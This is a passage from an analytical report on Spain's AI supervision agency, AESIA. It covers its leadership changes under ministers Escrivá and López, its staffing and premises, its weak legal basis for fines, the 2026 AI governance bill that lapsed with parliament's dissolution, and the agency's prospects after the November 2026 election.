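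Much of this repeated the 2023 programme under new names. Artigas's officials had also wanted a think tank, guides, a sandbox and voluntary certification, and the 2023 statute already referred to "ethical and humanist" AI. The slides opened with productivity and growth, much as the recovery plan had. They included a promise of broad participation by civil society, social partners and small companies, but the council still had only one outside seat. In June the ministry also set up an International Advisory Council on AI, which first met in Madrid on the 20th and 21st. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), it would advise on AESIA's start-up. But Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) shows that it was set up to advise the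 ministry, so it gave the agency no independent voice.

AESIA's legal role did change in substance. In 2023 officials had expected it to be the single national supervisor. By June 2024 the slides described it as a market surveillance authority and Spain's single point of contact with the EU, coordinating other authorities that supervise particular sectors. They gave examples of the high-risk systems it would check, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and a timetable that ran to 2027. The change in role came from the final text of the AI Act, and any minister would have had to make it.

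Evaluating ALIA was also new, and the government had a choice in this case. The Secretariat of State was responsible for the strategy that promoted these models, and its head was president of the agency that would assess them. The slides presented the evaluation partly as a way to produce good practices, which is a reasonable first exercise for a team with no experience. It would be a poor test of the agency's impartiality, because a critical report would embarrass the agency's president.

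The revised action plan of August 2024 gave AESIA the task of setting up an AI safety institute to study technical, systemic and ethical risks and coordinate with similar institutes abroad. The 2023 statute contains no such function. The plan's list of functions also replaced the voluntary certification scheme with looser evaluation frameworks and codes of conduct, but kept the statute's phrase about avoiding over-regulation.

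The plan also changes "technical independence", one of the agency's principles in the statute, to "independence", but this edit is probably unimportant. The definition is almost the same, and an action plan cannot override a royal decree, so the revision did not change the ministry's powers over AESIA.

Escrivá left in early September 2024 to become governor of the Bank of Spain, and Óscar López replaced him. Belda had then been director for less than three months. On 24 September, the cabinet dismissed Ledo as secretary of state on López's proposal (BOE's *Real Decreto 982/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024)) and gave her post to González Veracruz (BOE's *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024)). AESIA thus had its third president in nine months. Belda stayed on as director and left later, while López was minister.

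## Óscar López's ministry, September 2024 to December 2026

Óscar López was Prime Minister Sánchez's chief of staff before he became digital minister. In January 2025 he also became leader of the Socialist party in Madrid. His new secretary of state, González Veracruz, was a former Socialist member of parliament. These two party politicians replaced two economists, Escrivá and Ledo, but they kept AESIA's director, Ignasi Belda, who ran the agency for another sixteen months.

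### Staff, premises and money

AESIA's first employees worked from home. In February 2025 they moved into the first floor of the Casa de Veeduría, in the centre of A Coruña, as a temporary base while La Terraza was renovated. eSmartCity (2025) reported that the Governing Council met in the city for the first time on 14 February to review the agency's first months and set its goals for the year. By September 2026 the agency was in La Terraza, where officials from Poland and Lithuania came for advice on applying the AI Act, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

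In December 2025 the ministry expected the agency's staff to reach 55 in the following quarter. Ten months later its director said the team had 50 people, so either some posts were still empty or he was rounding. The founding plan had set out 41 posts but allowed for more if the agency gained new powers, and the final AI Act gave it several.

The ministry's December announcement gives neither a budget for the agency nor the number of vacant posts. Parliament passed no new state budget for 2024 or 2025, so the 2023 budget, which predates AESIA's statute, rolled over. The temporary arrangement under which the ministry pays AESIA's expenses has therefore probably lasted much longer than the statute's drafters expected. It leaves the agency more dependent on the minister than they intended.

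The data protection authority's estimate of its needs gives some idea of whether AESIA's staff of about fifty is enough. In its 2026 report on the government's AI bill, the AEPD estimated that its share of the supervision would cost €3 million, for a new subdirectorate with 31 posts and seven support staff. It later added €450,000 for duties in a revised draft. The AEPD had reason to estimate high because it was asking for money, but it wanted 38 people for a few categories of AI system, while AESIA had about fifty for most of the others, as well as its training, advice and international work.

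### The power to impose fines

The AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but Spain had not laid down the detailed rules on penalties that the Act leaves to each member state. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) nevertheless reports that AESIA has had full power since that month to impose fines of up to €35 million, an amount that also comes from the Act.

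eSmartCity (2025) reported that the cabinet approved a draft law under the urgent procedure in March 2025, with a penalty regime due to apply from that August. López's ministry had meant to meet the August deadline, but the cabinet did not send the bill to parliament until 26 May 2026, more than nine months late.

The government contradicts El Plural in the bill's explanatory memorandum, printed in the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), where it states that only a norm with the rank of law can define offences, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. Even if the agency replied that the AI Act applies directly in Spain and already contains the prohibitions and maximum fines, there would still be no Spanish rule on how to set a fine below the maximum or on which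 authority may fine whom. Any company that AESIA fined before the law passed would have had a strong case for challenging the fine in court.

AESIA has issued no publicly known fines, probably mainly because its legal basis is weak. The EU timetable is another reason. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. This left AESIA with much less to enforce in 2026 than its founders had expected.

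The agency could still monitor the market. In *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), an interview that the insurer MAPFRE Global Risks published in its magazine two weeks after he left, Belda described a mix of random checks and responses to complaints.

### From Belda to Gago

On 18 December 2025 the Governing Council dismissed Belda "at his own request", effective 6 January, according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). At the same meeting it appointed Alberto Gago, effective 7 January, according to BOE's second *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). González Veracruz proposed both decisions, and the members present approved them unanimously.

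Belda's reason for asking to leave does not appear in the official record or the ministry's announcement, and nothing in the record points to a dispute. González Veracruz had a successor ready the same day, which is consistent with either a resignation Belda had announced in advance or one the two had negotiated.

Gago came to AESIA from the Secretariat of State, where he headed the office for the Spain Digital 2030 plan and international affairs. He had started at the European Commission, where he worked for eight years on health policy and data legislation. He had then advised the secretary of state for four years, helping to design the AI sandbox, set up AESIA and negotiate the AI Act during Spain's presidency of the EU Council.

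The ministry gave Alberto Gago's background as its main reason for choosing him to lead AESIA. *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) cites his "deep knowledge" of the Secretariat since 2020 and describes his appointment as the start of a new stage in which AESIA would give citizens security and confidence in using AI.

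Gago was almost certainly appointed without an open competition. In 2024 the ministry had publicised its call for candidates and the number of applicants, but its announcement of Gago's appointment mentions no call, panel or rival candidate. Belda's post was also never publicly vacant, because the council filled it at the meeting that accepted his departure. The statute allows this, but it was a step back from the 2024 process.

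Gago's experience arguably made him the better choice to run a regulator. He had worked on European legislation for most of his career, while Belda had run a science park and a medical technology company. The objection to Gago concerns his independence, because he came straight from the office that oversees AESIA and had helped to build the sandbox and the agency. If AESIA had to examine one of the Secretariat's projects, Gago would be judging former colleagues, under a president who had been his superior.

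The two directors' stated priorities differ less than their careers. Belda listed awareness-raising and training first, "so that nobody is left behind", then supervision, the sandbox and a laboratory of ideas on the effects of AI. Gago told a business club in October 2026 that regulation must become "a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation", according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas* (2026). He described the agency as a supervisor that also supports and guides companies, citing 16 practical guides drawn from the sandbox, more than 500 AI literacy activities and the ideas laboratory, which by then had 27 specialists. The agency had answered over 1,200 queries sent to its public mailbox, up from just over 500 when Belda left.

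Gago emphasised business partly because of his audience. A month earlier, he had called for more transparency and responsibility in AI but rejected the idea that it was out of control (Europa Press, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"*, 2026). That September, the agency also organised AI training for the state security forces (Código Cero, *AESIA e Delegación do Goberno impulsan a formación en IA*, 2026) and discussed joint work on AI literacy with the local university (Universidade da Coruña, *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns*, 2026). Under both directors, AESIA was mostly an advisory and training body, much as Artigas's officials had planned.

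### The AI governance bill

The bill that parliament published on 12 June 2026 would have given AESIA the legal basis it lacked and divided supervision among several authorities. La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office, called AESIA the "referee" of this system when it presented the bill, and stressed that existing sectoral authorities would do much of the supervising.

| Authority | AI systems it would supervise |
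|---|---|
| AESIA | Systems with no other supervisor, and high-risk systems in elections |
| AEPD | Migration and border management, biometric identification and categorisation |
| General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), the judges' governing body | Justice and law enforcement |
| Bank of Spain, securities regulator (CNMV) and the government's insurance directorate | Finance and insurance |
| Existing product-safety authorities | AI in the products they already regulate |

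AESIA would also run the national sandbox, receive complaints on behalf of all the authorities and coordinate the publication of penalties. If a product-safety authority reported that it lacked the means to supervise AI, AESIA could temporarily take over the work. Using a prohibited system or failing to report a serious incident would be a very serious offence, while most breaches of the rules for high-risk systems would be serious offences.

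The bill would also require state-level public bodies, but not regional or local ones, to register their AI systems and appoint an AI delegate. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital presented an inventory of systems used in administrative procedures as one of the bill's main features. AESIA could therefore have found out more easily what the government was using, but public bodies, including ministries, would have faced only warnings and corrective measures instead of fines.

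One provision of the bill would have let the tax agency keep more of its systems private by strengthening the confidentiality of algorithms used against tax fraud. AEDAF, an association of tax advisers, objected in its *Enmiendas al Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso* (2026) that this would shield the tax office's AI from both AESIA and the AEPD. Keeping the algorithms from taxpayers is reasonable, since people could evade a fraud detector if they knew its rules, but that does not justify withholding them from a supervisor bound by confidentiality.

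### What the bill did about independence

According to the memorandum, supervisors of AI in policing, borders, justice and democratic processes need special independence. For this reason, the government gave border systems to the AEPD and justice systems to the CGPJ. But a different provision gave election systems to AESIA, although article 74.8 of the AI Act requires the same stricter independence for them. Of all the powers in the bill, this one suited AESIA's structure least, because a governing party has an interest in how a supervisor treats AI in an election campaign.

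The government may have seen the problem, because the bill allowed six months to adapt AESIA to one of the types of public body in article 84 of Law 40/2015, so that it could carry out its new functions properly. But article 84 lists nearly every type of state body, including independent authorities and state agencies, and AESIA is already a state agency. The clause, as the memorandum describes it, would therefore have allowed a government to make AESIA independent but not required it to.

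The bill would also have let the Secretariat of State propose a supervisor for any prohibited or high-risk use that the EU added to the AI Act, with the Council of Ministers making the choice. AESIA's president would thus have proposed how to divide new work between AESIA and bodies that the government does not control.

The AEPD's lawyers had examined an earlier draft. Besides objecting to AESIA's coordination and assistance powers, they opposed a duty to send AESIA yearly reports on the AEPD's resources, when the AI Act requires reports to the Commission only every two years. They also objected to AESIA's power to take measures after serious incidents involving systems the AEPD supervised. They noted that the draft punished police for using live facial recognition without authorisation, although Spain had no rules on how to obtain that authorisation.

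In its impact assessment for that draft, the government claimed the law would cost nothing because AESIA already had staff who could help the other authorities with technical work. The AEPD replied that technical help would not cover complaints, inspections or incident records, and that the AI Act requires each authority to have adequate resources of its own. The AEPD was right on this point, since an agency of about fifty people could hardly lend staff to several other supervisors and also do its own job.

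The government made some concessions. The AEPD had suggested that judicial authorities should supervise systems for investigating crime, and the final allocation gives the CGPJ supervision of law enforcement systems. The AEPD had also asked for an explicit exemption from AESIA's technical assistance, but the bill kept the assistance and added only that it must never compromise another authority's independence. The Secretariat's AI directorate kept the power to punish the bodies that certify high-risk systems, although the AEPD would be one of those bodies for certain police and migration systems. In June 2026 the AEPD's president, Lorenzo Cotino, told El HuffPost that he was still worried the bill did not involve his agency enough (*Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'*, 2026).

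### Parliament runs out of time

Parliament had created AESIA through one provision in a much larger law, so the bill was parliament's best chance to debate how AI supervision should work. The Bureau of Congress sent the bill to the Economy committee on 8 June and gave parties until 30 June to propose amendments. It was still before the committee in August, according to the Congreso de los Diputados dossier on the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

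The bill almost certainly lapsed when parliament was dissolved in early October for the November election, because under the standing orders of Congress nearly all pending business ends with a dissolution. To become law before then, it would have had to pass the committee, the full Congress and the Senate in about a month of ordinary sittings. As an organic law, the type that Spain's constitution requires for fundamental rights and the electoral system, it also needed an absolute majority in Congress, which Sánchez's party did not have on its own.

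The government is mainly responsible for this. It took fourteen months to turn the draft into a bill, which used up most of the time that parliament could have spent on it. On 8 October, after the election had been called, López described Spain as a pioneer in regulating AI, according to Europa Press' *El Gobierno espera aprobar "en breve" y antes del 29N* (2026). Spain had been a pioneer in creating the agency, but it still had no law on penalties.

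### The election of 29 November 2026

The Partido Popular (PP), the main conservative party, won the general election and has a clear majority together with Vox, which is further to its right. *PP y Vox ponen fin a la era de Sánchez* (Rodríguez, 2026) put their combined total at 186 of the 350 seats in Congress, ten more than they need. Vox has 52 of these (Téllez, 2026, *«Misión cumplida, hemos echado a Sánchez»*), which leaves 134 for the PP. Votes from Spaniards abroad later gave the Socialists a 117th seat, in A Coruña, at the expense of the Galician nationalist BNG, according to *El PSOE gana el voto CERA en al menos 42 circunscripciones* (El Español, 2026). The overseas count covered 50 of the 52 constituencies by 8 December, and the change did not affect the majority.

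*Claves del 29N* (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026) concluded that the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, will be able to govern. Sánchez's government stays on as a caretaker until Congress elects a prime minister and the new cabinet takes office. López therefore keeps the digital ministry for now, and González Veracruz keeps the Secretariat of State and AESIA's presidency.

AESIA can continue its daily work in the meantime, including checks, advice and training. The caretaker government cannot send parliament a new AI bill, so the gap in AESIA's penalty powers will last at least until the next government acts. González Veracruz could in theory propose a new director to the council, but doing so would be hard to defend as ordinary business, and pointless, since her successor could reverse it within days.

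Neither the PP nor Vox has a known plan for AESIA. If Feijóo chooses a smaller cabinet, he could merge the digital portfolio into another ministry by royal decree, the same instrument Sánchez used in 2023 to separate it from the economy portfolio, and AESIA would move with its policy area. If he also abolished the Secretariat of State, the decree would have to reassign its functions, because the statute ties the agency's presidency to the post of Secretary of State. He would still need a supervisor, since the AI Act requires Spain to have at least one market surveillance authority.

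Gago has no fixed term, so if the secretary of state's post survives, its new holder could have him replaced quickly. A new minister may want someone else because Gago spent years as an adviser in the outgoing Secretariat, but his knowledge of the AI Act is a reason to keep him while Spain still has to write its penalty rules.

Moving the agency out of A Coruña would be more difficult, because it would need a new decision by the Council of Ministers and the state has already renovated La Terraza and moved staff there. Granada, which challenged the original choice in court, might welcome a new competition. But Feijóo was president of Galicia from 2009 to 2022, and taking a state agency away from the region would lose him support there.
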